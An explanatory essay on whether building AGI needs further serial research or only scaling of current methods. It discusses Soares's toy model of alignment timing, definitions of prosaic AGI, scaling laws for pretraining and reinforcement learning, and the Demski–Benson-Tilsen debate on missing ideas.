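# Whether building AGI needs further serial research or only the scaling of current methods

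## The question and the two kinds of research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers disagree about how much work remains before AGI and what kind of work it is. Some think developers can build AGI by enlarging and refining current methods. These methods are large neural networks trained on data and by reinforcement learning (the system makes attempts and is adjusted according to how each one scores), together with the tools and software around them. Others think that some ideas about intelligence are still missing and that researchers will have to find them one after another, which takes years even in a large and well-funded field. An intermediate position is that the field needs a few more ideas, but of the sort it has produced every few years anyway.

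The question is what research we still need to build an AGI that works, whether or not it does what we want. An AGI is unaligned if its makers have not solved how to make it pursue the goals they intend. An unaligned AGI is not necessarily malicious, and it might even behave well by luck.

The question specifies "unaligned" AGI in order to compare two kinds of research. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, while alignment research tries to make them pursue intended goals. The two may take different amounts of time. If, to use invented numbers, a working AGI were ten years of research away and the knowledge needed for a safe one were fifteen years away, then for five years people could build only unaligned AGI. If the numbers were reversed, the alignment researchers would finish first. An estimate of how hard alignment is therefore has little use without an estimate of how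 hard AGI is.

The comparison dates back to at least 2013. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that the most likely reason we would never get "friendly AI", roughly what people now call aligned AI, was the problem's "total serial research depth". He thought unfriendly AI could come from cobbling together many pieces and would gain more from raw computing power. More people and money would therefore speed up unfriendly AI more, and slower economic growth would help by delaying the deadline. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* restates the argument more plainly: safety work probably depends more on insights that build on one another. An insight is a new idea about how to build intelligence, rather than a refined or larger version of a known method.

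### Serial and parallel research

Parallel research is work that many people can divide among themselves and do at once. Serial research consists of steps that must follow one another, so adding people cannot shorten it below a minimum number of years. Most projects involve both. Serial time is the number of calendar years left for steps that depend on one another. It differs from labour, which is measured in person-years. A hundred people working for one year and one person working for a hundred years both supply a hundred person-years, but the hundred people have only one year of serial time.

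To explain why hiring more researchers can stop helping, Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from a difference between making goods and finding ideas. A manufacturer who doubles every input can at least double output. But if two research teams do the same work, the second team's effort is mostly wasted, because a second copy of an algorithm is worth almost nothing. More researchers therefore speed up research only if they can work on different useful tasks at the same time and somebody can combine the results.

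Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers are trying to produce each robot more quickly or cheaply. However many engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify an improvement, implement it and test it, probably over several rounds. AI experiments are limited in the same way, because some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs in parallel, but shortening each run takes something like faster chips.

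Better tools could lower the minimum, however. With a good enough simulator of the production line, the engineers could test many changes at once and would need fewer rounds. Whether a piece of research is serial depends partly on the tools available, so anyone who claims that a problem needs 25 years is also predicting which tools people will have during that time.

### Soares's toy model

In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI quantified the idea for alignment. He was answering researchers who argue that work advancing capabilities is justified because it advances alignment even more.

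Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. Soares added that it would more realistically take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The remaining 100 consist of four pieces of 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of them sooner.

Now suppose that AGI is 26 years away. If work on the four long pieces starts today, it will finish in 25 years, a year before AGI arrives. Then suppose that some project completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work but brings AGI forward by two years, to 24 years from now. In the model this is fatal, because each of the four long pieces still needs another year when AGI arrives, and finishing the other work doesn't make up for that. The usual accounting would count the project as a large gain, since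 it solves nine tenths of the problem and brings AGI only two years closer.

Several readers found the model confusing, and one rephrased it as three stages of at least five years each, where each stage can begin only when the previous one is complete, for a total of at least fifteen years. In Soares's version, different people can work on the four long pieces at the same time, so the constraint is the minimum time each piece takes. If the pieces had to be done one after another, they would take a century, and an AGI 26 years away would arrive far too early, with or without the two-year loss.

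A general rule covers both versions. Let W be the total work in person-years, N the number of people and L the length in years of the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. The time T to finish then satisfies

T ≥ max(W / N, L).

In Soares's model W is 1,000 and L is 25. Twenty people need 50 years, since 1,000 divided by 20 is 50, and for them the shortage of people is what hurts. Forty people can finish in exactly 25 years: four of them take the long pieces, and the other 36 do five short pieces each, which comes to 180 pieces and 900 person-years. Beyond forty, extra people gain nothing at all. Four hundred still need 25 years, and so do four thousand. (This assumes that everybody does useful work all the time; with the waste that Soares allows for, the number of people needed is larger but the floor stays where it is.)

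So the conclusion about 26 and 24 years assumes that some pieces of alignment research need a long minimum time, and that AGI will arrive at about the time they would be finished. If AGI were 60 years away, losing two years would matter little. If it were ten years away, the long pieces could not be finished in time anyway, and the two years would matter only if the 25-year figure was too pessimistic. Soares offered the numbers as an illustration and said that his real picture was more complex. He expects long pieces largely because of the history of mathematics and physics, where he sees fields needing a new generation before they find the right concepts.

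### Whether building AGI has a serial part too

The model covers only alignment. A reader asked Soares in the comments whether he had a similar model for building an unaligned AGI, and pointed out that much depends on the answer.

Suppose that AGI needs one idea that takes 20 years to find, plus a mass of engineering that the existing laboratories could do in five. A laboratory that cuts the engineering to three years does not bring AGI any closer, because the idea still takes 20. Its researchers could reasonably say that their work uses up none of the serial time that alignment needs. Progress on the idea would bring AGI closer. But if no such idea is needed and only the engineering remains, the same laboratory has brought AGI forward by two years. The reader made the same point in general terms, saying that work that advances both alignment and capabilities is less worrying if, on the capabilities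 side, it advances only the parallel part.

The reader added that, "unfortunately", Soares probably thought building an unaligned AGI needed few further serial years, if any. The comment suggested that this might be another way of stating the prosaic AGI claim, which says that AGI is within reach of roughly current methods without fundamentally new insights. This restatement is useful because it turns a vague dispute about "paradigms" into one about the length of the longest chain of serial research. But it is not quite exact, and we need the original claim to see where it fails.

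### What prosaic AGI means

The term "prosaic AGI" comes from a November 2016 text by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He defined it as AGI that can replicate human behaviour but involves no qualitatively new ideas about "how intelligence works". Building it would also reveal no "unknown unknowns", meaning important things that people had not known to ask about. (Replicating human behaviour, in his sense, is close to doing the full range of intellectual work, though he also discusses prosaic systems well beyond human level.) In his sketch of such a system, a large neural network might reproduce the fast part of human thought, which takes no deliberation, and somebody could then couple it to simple mechanisms such as short-term memory, long-term memory and attention.

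Christiano expected developers to find out along the way which approach works best, fill in many details of design and training, and have experimental data, but none of this counts as a new idea about intelligence. He also suggested what amounts to a practical test, which is whether somebody can already write code and say that it might work, given enough computing power and a lot of fiddling with the settings. Prosaic AGI met this test, but the alignment proposals of the time were nowhere near it because nobody knew what code to write. He put the chance of prosaic AGI above one in ten, mainly because of the record of learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation. He wanted to persuade alignment researchers to start work on aligning it at once and not wait for a better picture of what AGI would look like.

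What counts as "current methods" changes over time. People who use the term "prosaic" have noticed that every technique becomes prosaic once it stops being new. One of them proposed, not very seriously, putting the year in front of the term, but the year does matter. When Christiano wrote, nobody had yet published the transformer, the network design on which today's large language models rest. Someone who says in 2026 that current methods are enough can draw on ten more years of ideas than someone who said it in 2016, so their claim is easier to defend.

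### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that AGI will be prosaic may mean any of three things. From the boldest to the most cautious:

- (a) *Same recipe.* AGI will come from what developers do now, only larger.
- (b) *Same family.* AGI will come from large neural networks trained on data and by reinforcement learning, with ordinary engineering and new training stages along the way.
- (c) *No new understanding.* AGI will come without anybody learning anything fundamental about how intelligence works, whatever the engineering looks like.

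The same-recipe claim is about scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and larger models with essentially the same method. Discussions of scaling often use a wider measure called effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses four times as many chips, and a better algorithm gets 2.5 times as much out of each, effective compute rises tenfold. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reported in August 2025 that effective compute for AI training was rising by about that much each year. A rise in effective compute does not by itself support the same-recipe claim, because part of the rise comes from changes to the recipe.

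The same-family claim leaves room for such changes. Developers now usually add a stage of reinforcement learning after a language model has learned to predict text. The need for this stage counts against the view that text prediction alone would reach AGI, but somebody who held the same-family claim would expect it.

Christiano's definition is the no-new-understanding claim, though his sketch of a network with memory and attention attached also fits the same-family claim. The no-new-understanding claim can be true even if the same-family claim is false. This would happen if an automated search, something like artificial evolution, found an AGI whose design had little in common with today's networks and nobody could say why it worked.

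Many disputes about prosaic AGI come from confusing these claims. People often restate Christiano's definition as the view that scaling current techniques far enough will produce AGI, which turns the most cautious claim into something close to the boldest. Critics then refute the bold claim with evidence that some kind of scaling has slowed, and defenders reply that they meant only the cautious one.

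The meaning of *prosaic* can also slide in the other direction and become broader. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay that expects a different paradigm to replace large language models, discusses the reply that a new paradigm "would just be another variety of ML" (machine learning). That may be true, but machine learning is a much wider category than the current family of methods. A defender who retreats to this reply stretches *prosaic* to cover nearly anything that learns, which gives up most of what made the claim informative.

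*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* makes a different mistake. It describes the view that current systems scale to AGI as the extraordinary claim that we have more or less found the "grand unified theory of cognition". Few defenders of prosaic AGI need to claim this. They argue that people can build AGI without such a theory, much as they bred better cattle long before they knew about genes. The critic may still be right that current systems will not scale to AGI, but the lack of a theory is not evidence for this unless someone has already shown that AGI requires one.

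The commenter takes prosaic AGI to mean that little or no serial research remains. This translation fits the same-recipe claim best. Training runs and building data centres would still take time, but that is not research. The translation fits the same-family claim less well, because new training stages come out of rounds of experiment, and each round has to wait for the one before. It can fail for the no-new-understanding claim, because blind trial and error might go on for decades without anyone learning anything about intelligence.

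It can also fail in the other direction, since an AGI that requires an insight need not be far off. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that its expected new paradigm will need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence, a level well above the human one. This estimate is very low and unusual, as the essay acknowledges, and it doesn't cover how long people will take to reach the starting point. But someone who accepts it can reject prosaic AGI in all three strengths and still expect the final stage of research to be short.

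## The case that current methods are enough

In 2016, Christiano claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above one in ten, not that it was likely. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and over the previous thirty years learning algorithms had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required people to understand "how to think".

He added that the route would not have surprised people in the past. Christiano thought that a researcher in 1990 who had to sketch a specific design for an AGI could easily have given a 10 to 20 per cent chance to the approach he was now calling prosaic. After watching learning methods succeed for 26 years, that researcher should presumably have given it a higher chance by 2016. But the researcher is imaginary, and hindsight makes it easy to credit them with a good guess.

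These reasons support a modest figure. If nobody can show that something is impossible, we shouldn't rule it out, but that alone gives us no reason to expect it. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano called AI based on learning "reasonably likely" and said that learning would probably play a part in powerful AI even if other techniques did too. He had no strong view on whether finding out that AGI would not be prosaic would make him expect it earlier or later. All of this concerns the no-new-understanding claim, the most cautious of the three. Other writers have since defended bolder ones.

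### The record of general methods

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that use computation win in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He reasoned that if computation stayed fixed, researchers could make progress only by building human knowledge into their programs. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, much more computation becomes available, and simpler methods then overtake the programs built on human knowledge.

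Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Computer vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and cylinders, but have since replaced these with neural networks that have very little built-in knowledge. Sutton argues that in each field, built-in knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning with more computation.

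Sutton's essay is about a broad class of methods, although people often cite it as a reason to think that today's systems need only become larger. In each of his cases, somebody first had to invent or adapt a way of using the computation. He wants developers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity for themselves. This supports part of the claim that no new understanding is needed, because nobody would have to understand the contents of a mind to build one. It leaves open whether researchers have already found all the meta-methods they need.

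Sutton himself seems far from convinced by large language models, according to Patel, who interviewed him in 2025. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from February 2026, Patel paraphrased Sutton's objection that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn how to use Excel.

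### Scaling laws

In 2020 the case gained a formula. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss measures how bad its predictions are, so lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues found that year that loss falls smoothly as a power of the computing power used in training. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the laws in 2022, mainly by changing how developers should divide a budget between a larger model and more data. A scaling law of this kind has the form

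L(C) = E + a × C^(−α).

Here C is the training compute and L is the loss. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because text can't be predicted perfectly. The constants a and α come from fitting the curve to experiments.

Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), used a fitted law in which E is zero:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048).

C is measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second. Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in May 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), a cut of 10.5 per cent. A thousand times as much would cut the loss by 28 per cent, to 1.24. Halving it from 1.73 would take almost two million times as much compute as GPT-3.

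These returns look poor, but they are predictable. A developer can estimate from small runs how much a large one will lower the loss. Achieving that reduction takes no new insight, though the developer may run short of money, chips, electricity or text. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had expected the curves to start bending at around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but GPT-3 had 175 billion and its loss still followed the trend.

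### From lower loss to general ability

A lower loss is useful only if the model also becomes more capable. Gwern gives the usual argument that it does, which he calls the pretraining thesis. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. What people write depends on grammar, facts, causes and other people's motives, so a model that predicts their writing well enough must have learned about these things.

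Gwern follows an imaginary model through training and measures its loss in bits per character. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell words brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense. After that, large gains in understanding produce tiny gains in prediction. In a sentence about Janelle and her ice cream, a model that always picks "she" beats one that picks "he" or "she" at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. People reach about 0.7 bits, and he thinks most of what we call intelligence lies in the last few tenths of a bit that separate the model from people.

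Gwern argues that when a model has enough training text, memorising it becomes less effective than learning general procedures. A network can store thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general procedure for addition, but it cannot store every sum on the internet. At some point the procedure becomes the simplest way to predict the text well, and training favours it. GPT-3 seemed to support this. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, yet it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had designed.

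Gwern drew the strong scaling hypothesis from this: once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. This is very nearly the same-recipe claim. He contrasted it with a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind. On that view, researchers must still find the right algorithm for each part of a mammal's brain, although each algorithm can then scale. He guessed that this serial research would take another decade or two, whereas under the strong hypothesis the necessary inventions already exist.

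His own expectations were looser than the strong hypothesis and closer to the same-family claim. He imagined a much larger network, trained on text, images, video and robotics, at the centre of an agent that plans and learns by reinforcement. Two years later, Gwern judged in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the hypothesis "holds up".

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also offers some theoretical support. It starts from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, updates the weights as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but most of its computation could in principle go into prediction. A large network that learns to predict a wide range of data roughly approximates the ideal predictor, and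 the approximation improves with scale. Developers could then add planning to get a general agent.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that the current paradigm might go well beyond human level without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle. They count work on continual learning (learning that continues after initial training) as part of that paradigm, so they are defending the same-family claim. They also call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and say that fundamental shortcomings may still appear. Shane Legg, one of the co-authors, co-founded DeepMind, the lab to which Gwern had attributed the weak hypothesis.

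Arguments like these establish at most what would happen eventually, and the pseudonymous blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, explained why this isn't enough. The blogger divided the case for scaling into four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding compute and data.
2. The loss might fall all the way to the true randomness of text.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large fraction of all human capabilities.
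4. Models become smarter fast enough, as the loss falls, for feasible increases in scale to matter.

The blogger accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth. If a noticeably smarter model needs ten times as much compute, the scaling law is informative about the next few years. But if it needs 10^100 times as much, the first three steps can all be true and scaling will still never produce an AGI. The abilities we care about might all depend on a final reduction in loss that is too small to measure.

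Gwern had raised a similar doubt, writing that plenty of algorithms solve AI in theory but some of them need computers bigger than the universe. He thought GPT-3 was so much more capable than GPT-2 that this doubt was largely resolved. But he said he did not know what a further 30 per cent cut in the loss would bring, and knew of nobody who did.

Even the comparison with GPT-2 was open to dispute. nost pointed out that on most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either prompting failed to bring out much of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added little.

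Developers have no formula for predicting a model's abilities from its loss, so they train a larger model and see what it can do. The models that followed GPT-3 provide many more observations, but developers also changed their training methods, so few of these observations isolate the effect of scale.

### Scaling reinforcement learning

Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI and now runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote down "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017 and told Patel in February 2026 that he still held it. The hypothesis covered more than language models from the start. He thinks that clever techniques matter very little and that only about seven things matter much. Four of them are the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, and the length of training. Another is an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching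 a goal by reinforcement learning. The last two help keep the calculations in a large training run numerically stable.

Reinforcement learning therefore fits the hypothesis, and Amodei says that it scales just as pretraining did. Performance on mathematics contests and many other tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time. He also expects the skills to generalise to other tasks, and compares the present with the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did badly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Similarly, developers started reinforcement learning on narrow tasks such as contest problems and are now moving to broader ones.

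Amodei gave a 90 per cent chance that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. He expected models to handle programming from start to finish within one or two years. His main remaining doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel, although he said that models' skills already carry over substantially to such tasks. He also granted that models need trillions of words to learn and people do not. He suggested that pretraining may fall somewhere between human learning and human evolution, and guessed that this unexplained difference doesn't matter.

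He is defending the same-family claim. His list does not specify a network design and allows more than one objective, though he speaks as if methods hardly matter. Researchers still have to find objectives that scale, and we can't tell from the hypothesis how many more the field will need.

Patel objected that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning. In fact Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had proposed one four months earlier, after experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. The share of problems it solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

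R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, for example, the model has made 91 per cent of its total gain at ten times C_mid and 99 per cent at a hundred times, so the second tenfold increase in compute adds only about 8 per cent of the total gain.

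Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. But the ceiling depended on the recipe. When they used more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A different loss function also raised it, as did a larger model. Many other popular adjustments changed how fast a run approached its ceiling but left the ceiling roughly the same.

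This counts against the same-recipe claim for reinforcement learning, since more compute in a fixed recipe eventually stops helping. But it fits the same-family claim well, because the arithmetic fix involved no discovery about the nature of intelligence and the final recipe combined methods that other researchers had already published. The experiment's design may also partly explain the ceilings. The share of problems solved can't rise above 1, so any such curve has to flatten, and these runs repeated the same training problems many times.

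*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, from October 2026, makes the existence of a ceiling harder to judge. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law,

R(C) = R₀ + B × log(C / C_ref),

where C_ref is a reference amount of compute and B is now the slope. Under this law every tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points, which is the pattern that Amodei describes. Both laws fit the measured range almost perfectly. They disagree about what happens later, and the plateau usually appears only at a stage that most training runs cannot afford to reach.

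Predictions from the fitted curves were reliable only up to about twice the compute used to fit them in mathematics, and were less reliable for coding and planning. By contrast, the law for text prediction held for GPT-3, which was several orders of magnitude beyond the models Kaplan and colleagues had fitted it to.

Researchers have extrapolated further in games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), also from October, laws fitted to small runs in two game environments, Starpilot and Craftax, predicted the results of runs with up to a hundred times the compute. The laws worked much better when the researchers measured skill by Elo rating, the system used in chess, than by average score. Even so, the study describes reinforcement learning as still lacking a guiding principle for predictable scaling. The public evidence therefore does not fully support Amodei's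 claim that the two kinds of training scale alike. His claim also rests on internal Anthropic results that outsiders cannot check.

### Changing method when one stalls

In a 2025 written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski offered a version of the case that does not depend on any particular scaling law. He began with a simpler argument, that language models had gone from writing like primary school pupils to writing like graduate students between 2018 and 2024, and it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped at the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that progress might well stop there because people wrote the text the models learn from. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had put it.

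His better argument is that laboratories have changed their methods when the old ones ran into such limits. A model that only predicts text can at best match what people are able to write in large quantities. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained on human judgements of its answers. The limit then became people's ability to tell a better answer from a worse one, which is higher, because we can often recognise a good answer that we could not have written. (In practice the limit was lower than this, Demski noted, because the judgements were often hasty and the model learned them imperfectly.)

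The second change came in September 2024 with "reasoning" models. Developers let a model work through problems at length, check its answers automatically and train it on the reasoning that succeeded. Human judgement no longer limits performance on tasks that can be checked this way, and some of the improvement carries over to other tasks. After two such changes in about four years, Demski saw no reason to expect the laboratories to stop making them.

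An audience member at an earlier live debate objected that Demski was playing whack-a-mole. Demski could suggest a fix for each weakness somebody named, but there would be others nobody had thought of, so a confident forecast needed a systematic understanding of intelligence. The objector borrowed this argument from AI safety, where people use it against piecemeal fixes. Demski answered that capabilities researchers can try again after a failed experiment, "with infinite retries", whereas once AI is powerful enough, the first safety problem that people miss may kill them. Demski added that capabilities researchers also find out quickly whether an idea works, while safety researchers find it hard to evaluate theirs.

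Demski agreed that the models of the time did badly on novel tasks and needed far more data than people do, and that AGI would be further off if this continued, but he doubted that these faults were fundamental. In the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much text as a person encounters, modified transformers had reached the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed, since GPT-2 was by then a very weak model. Demski thought the result was respectable for the small budgets involved, and he pointed out that larger models also tend to learn more from the same data. He also doubted that AI needed "once-a-century" insights, because in his experience somebody trying to speed up a typical algorithm can often find several improvements that together make it at least ten times faster.

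Demski defends a broad version of the same-family claim that lets laboratories add important new training stages as they go. This brings him close to the intermediate position, that the field needs a few more ideas of the sort it keeps producing. His argument is therefore hard to refute by showing that one kind of scaling has slowed. It still leaves a need for serial research, because unlimited retries make eventual success more likely but each one takes time.

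The two changes Demski describes came 22 months apart. If AGI needed two more changes of that size, made one after the other at the same pace, they would take less than four years. Ten would take about eighteen. The true pace could easily be different, because two changes are a very small sample and the gap between two products doesn't measure how long it takes to find an idea. Researchers were already training systems on human judgements in 2017, for example. Laboratories can also work on several obstacles at once. On Demski's argument, AGI will come soon only if few obstacles remain or most of them can be tackled in parallel.

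## The case that new ideas are still missing

Demski's opponent in that debate, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, thinks that many obstacles remain and that researchers will have to overcome a good number of them in sequence. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), he called this the "conceptual AGI" view, which holds that people will first build AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence. We already have some of these ideas, such as search, probability distributions and gradient descent (adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its errors). He thinks that such ideas depend largely on a few exceptional thinkers, and that many of the ideas can't be developed before earlier ones.

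Someone could hold this view and still believe that we already have every idea we need. Benson-Tilsen believes, though "not super strongly", that we don't. He also sets a high standard for AGI, by which he means a system that could change the world as much as humanity has, and in the same way, by working out how to work things out.

### What evolution had

Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence from nothing. Benson-Tilsen argued in the debate that it did so by accumulating many algorithmic ideas, meaning features of how the brain learns that an engineer would have had to invent. Evolution varied many parts of the design at once, over a very long time, and selected on the results of whole lifetimes. A mutation that slightly changes how a brain learns may take twenty years to have its full effect, but it will still spread if its carriers leave more descendants.

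AI developers get most of their feedback from short tasks. They also test changes in small training runs before paying for a large one, so they mainly learn about faults that show up early. Benson-Tilsen expects people to reach AGI about a million times faster than evolution did. But he also expects them to make the easiest advances first and build systems that are strong on short tasks with clear results and much weaker elsewhere.

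Benson-Tilsen agrees that running an artificial evolution with enough computing power would eventually lead to AGI. He expects the first attempts to produce almost nothing, however, because designing a simulated world in which anything interesting evolves would itself take new ideas. Shortcuts that save computation could easily remove the part of the search that mattered. Evolution also seems to need a lot of serial time.

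One commenter on the 2023 essay drew the opposite lesson from evolution. The commenter argued that because such a crude process solved the problem, the number of hard obstacles must be limited, and that language models show people can overcome some of them with far fewer resources than evolution used. This does limit how hard AGI can be, but only very loosely, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years.

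The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that AGI is unusually likely in this period because developers are moving through possible amounts of computing power faster than ever before. Benson-Tilsen replies that this argument holds only if all the necessary inputs are growing. The number of people thinking originally about intelligence has grown much less than the number of chips, and many of the new researchers extend or vary existing ideas. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles used to test AI systems, similarly complained in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because leading laboratories stopped publishing their research and excitement about language models drew attention away from everything else.

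Benson-Tilsen also answers the comparison with cattle breeding, which suggests that people can improve something without understanding it. He argues that breeders choose among animals that already work extremely well, while AI developers have no comparable stock of minds to choose from. If developers could alter and recombine digital copies of human brains, he would expect AGI substantially sooner.

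Another commenter, Nick Tarleton, suggested that this kind of analogy fails because developers who train on human writing are not starting from scratch. Benson-Tilsen thinks the writing omits what they need. Mathematicians publish a cleaned-up proof without the false starts and small habits of thought that led to it, and they couldn't describe most of those habits if they tried. He compares recovering this missing thinking from text to working out how a metal-casting machine works by watching commodity prices, which may be possible in principle but is a poor method.

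Demski identified a probable crux of their disagreement, which is whether the models and data of the next few years can contain enough of what matters in human thought for training to find it. Demski thinks they can, and that "more of the same" will gradually capture these habits of thought. If Demski is right, developers don't need to invent the missing ideas, because training will find them.

### The unstated induction

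Benson-Tilsen says that people who confidently expect AGI soon leave out a premise. In his reconstruction, they argue that AI systems are doing many tasks they could not do before. They grant that these systems may still do much worse on truly novel tasks, but conclude that current research will very soon produce systems that succeed on those too, because the list of tasks keeps growing.

The last step requires a reason to think that novel tasks belong on the same list. Benson-Tilsen compares it to seeing a carriage drawn by one horse, then two, four and eight, and expecting a team of horses to pull a skyscraper one day. People did later build much more powerful vehicles, but they had to invent several other technologies first. He likewise expects AI to keep improving, but thinks this is little evidence of how far any fixed set of methods can go.

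He also thinks that people have drawn only half the lesson from language models. When a model did something that we thought required general intelligence, we should have become more impressed by the model, but also concluded that the task required less general intelligence than we thought. If a person talks fluently about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, we can infer that they would recognise its structures in an unfamiliar problem, but we cannot infer this about a language model. Benson-Tilsen later gave the example of a search engine, which can put an excellent poem on the screen after a few keystrokes. Somebody who did not know that a person had written the poem would see this as an enormous advance in computing.

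Demski offered two ways to fill the gap. One is that models are already slightly creative and will become more so. The other is that they don't need much creativity to bring AGI closer, because taking over programming and routine experiments would free human researchers to find new paradigms faster.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that this would speed up the research that leads to AGI, but he doubts that it would more than double the pace. He is thinking of ideas that most researchers never have, and that a lucky one has once in a lifetime after a long struggle. He illustrates the limit with a program in which one part takes 50 per cent of the running time and two others take 25 per cent each. Cutting the first part from 50 to 1 reduces the total from 100 to 51, so the program runs about twice as fast. Cutting that part further, to 0.1, makes almost no difference to the total.

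His positive argument is that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, which computers do not contain by default, just as piles of steel don't happen to form bridges. He says we have no strong evidence that we possess all or most of these ideas. He concludes that we should be uncertain about when AGI will arrive and spread our expectations over many decades.

Demski agreed that ideas are needed but thought they would be easier to find. He pointed out that steel is much more likely to become a bridge when people are trying to build one, and that reasoning that ignores this could have "shown" that bridges were a long way off. He also cited the fact that he can talk to his computer much as he would to a person as evidence for his view.

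This exchange leaves Benson-Tilsen with a good case against near-certainty that AGI is close, but much less support for any particular long estimate. He cannot list the missing ideas, and in 2023 he wrote that he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would take. His argument therefore supports a wide range of possible lengths for the remaining chain of serial research, including some short ones.

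### A single missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, made the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years mentioned earlier. He agrees that language models will not become AGI, but he thinks what they lack may be fairly simple. He points to the human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, which consists of about a hundred million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He regards the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing.

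Two facts suggest to him that the algorithm is compact. The human genome has only about 25,000 genes, and they have to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain. Not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, science and rockets with a single brain design. No theory of the cortex is good enough to turn into a program that does what the cortex does.

The genome argument limits how long a description of the algorithm can be. We can infer very little from it about how hard the algorithm is to find, because a short answer can take a very long time to find. Byrnes uses this point himself when people ask why nobody has already found such a valuable algorithm. The million-dollar prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, went unclaimed for decades, but the proof might turn out to be short. Wheeled suitcases were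 also a simple idea, and they could have appeared years earlier than they did.

Byrnes also expects the algorithm to need little computing power. He guesses that a computer with something like one gaming graphics card could train it from scratch to human level, using a thousandth of the computing power that developers were using on language models in 2022. This is much more speculative. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells, and if each needed one byte of memory, the total would be 100 terabytes, thousands of times what such a card holds. Byrnes's estimate can be right only if a program needs far less memory than this calculation suggests.

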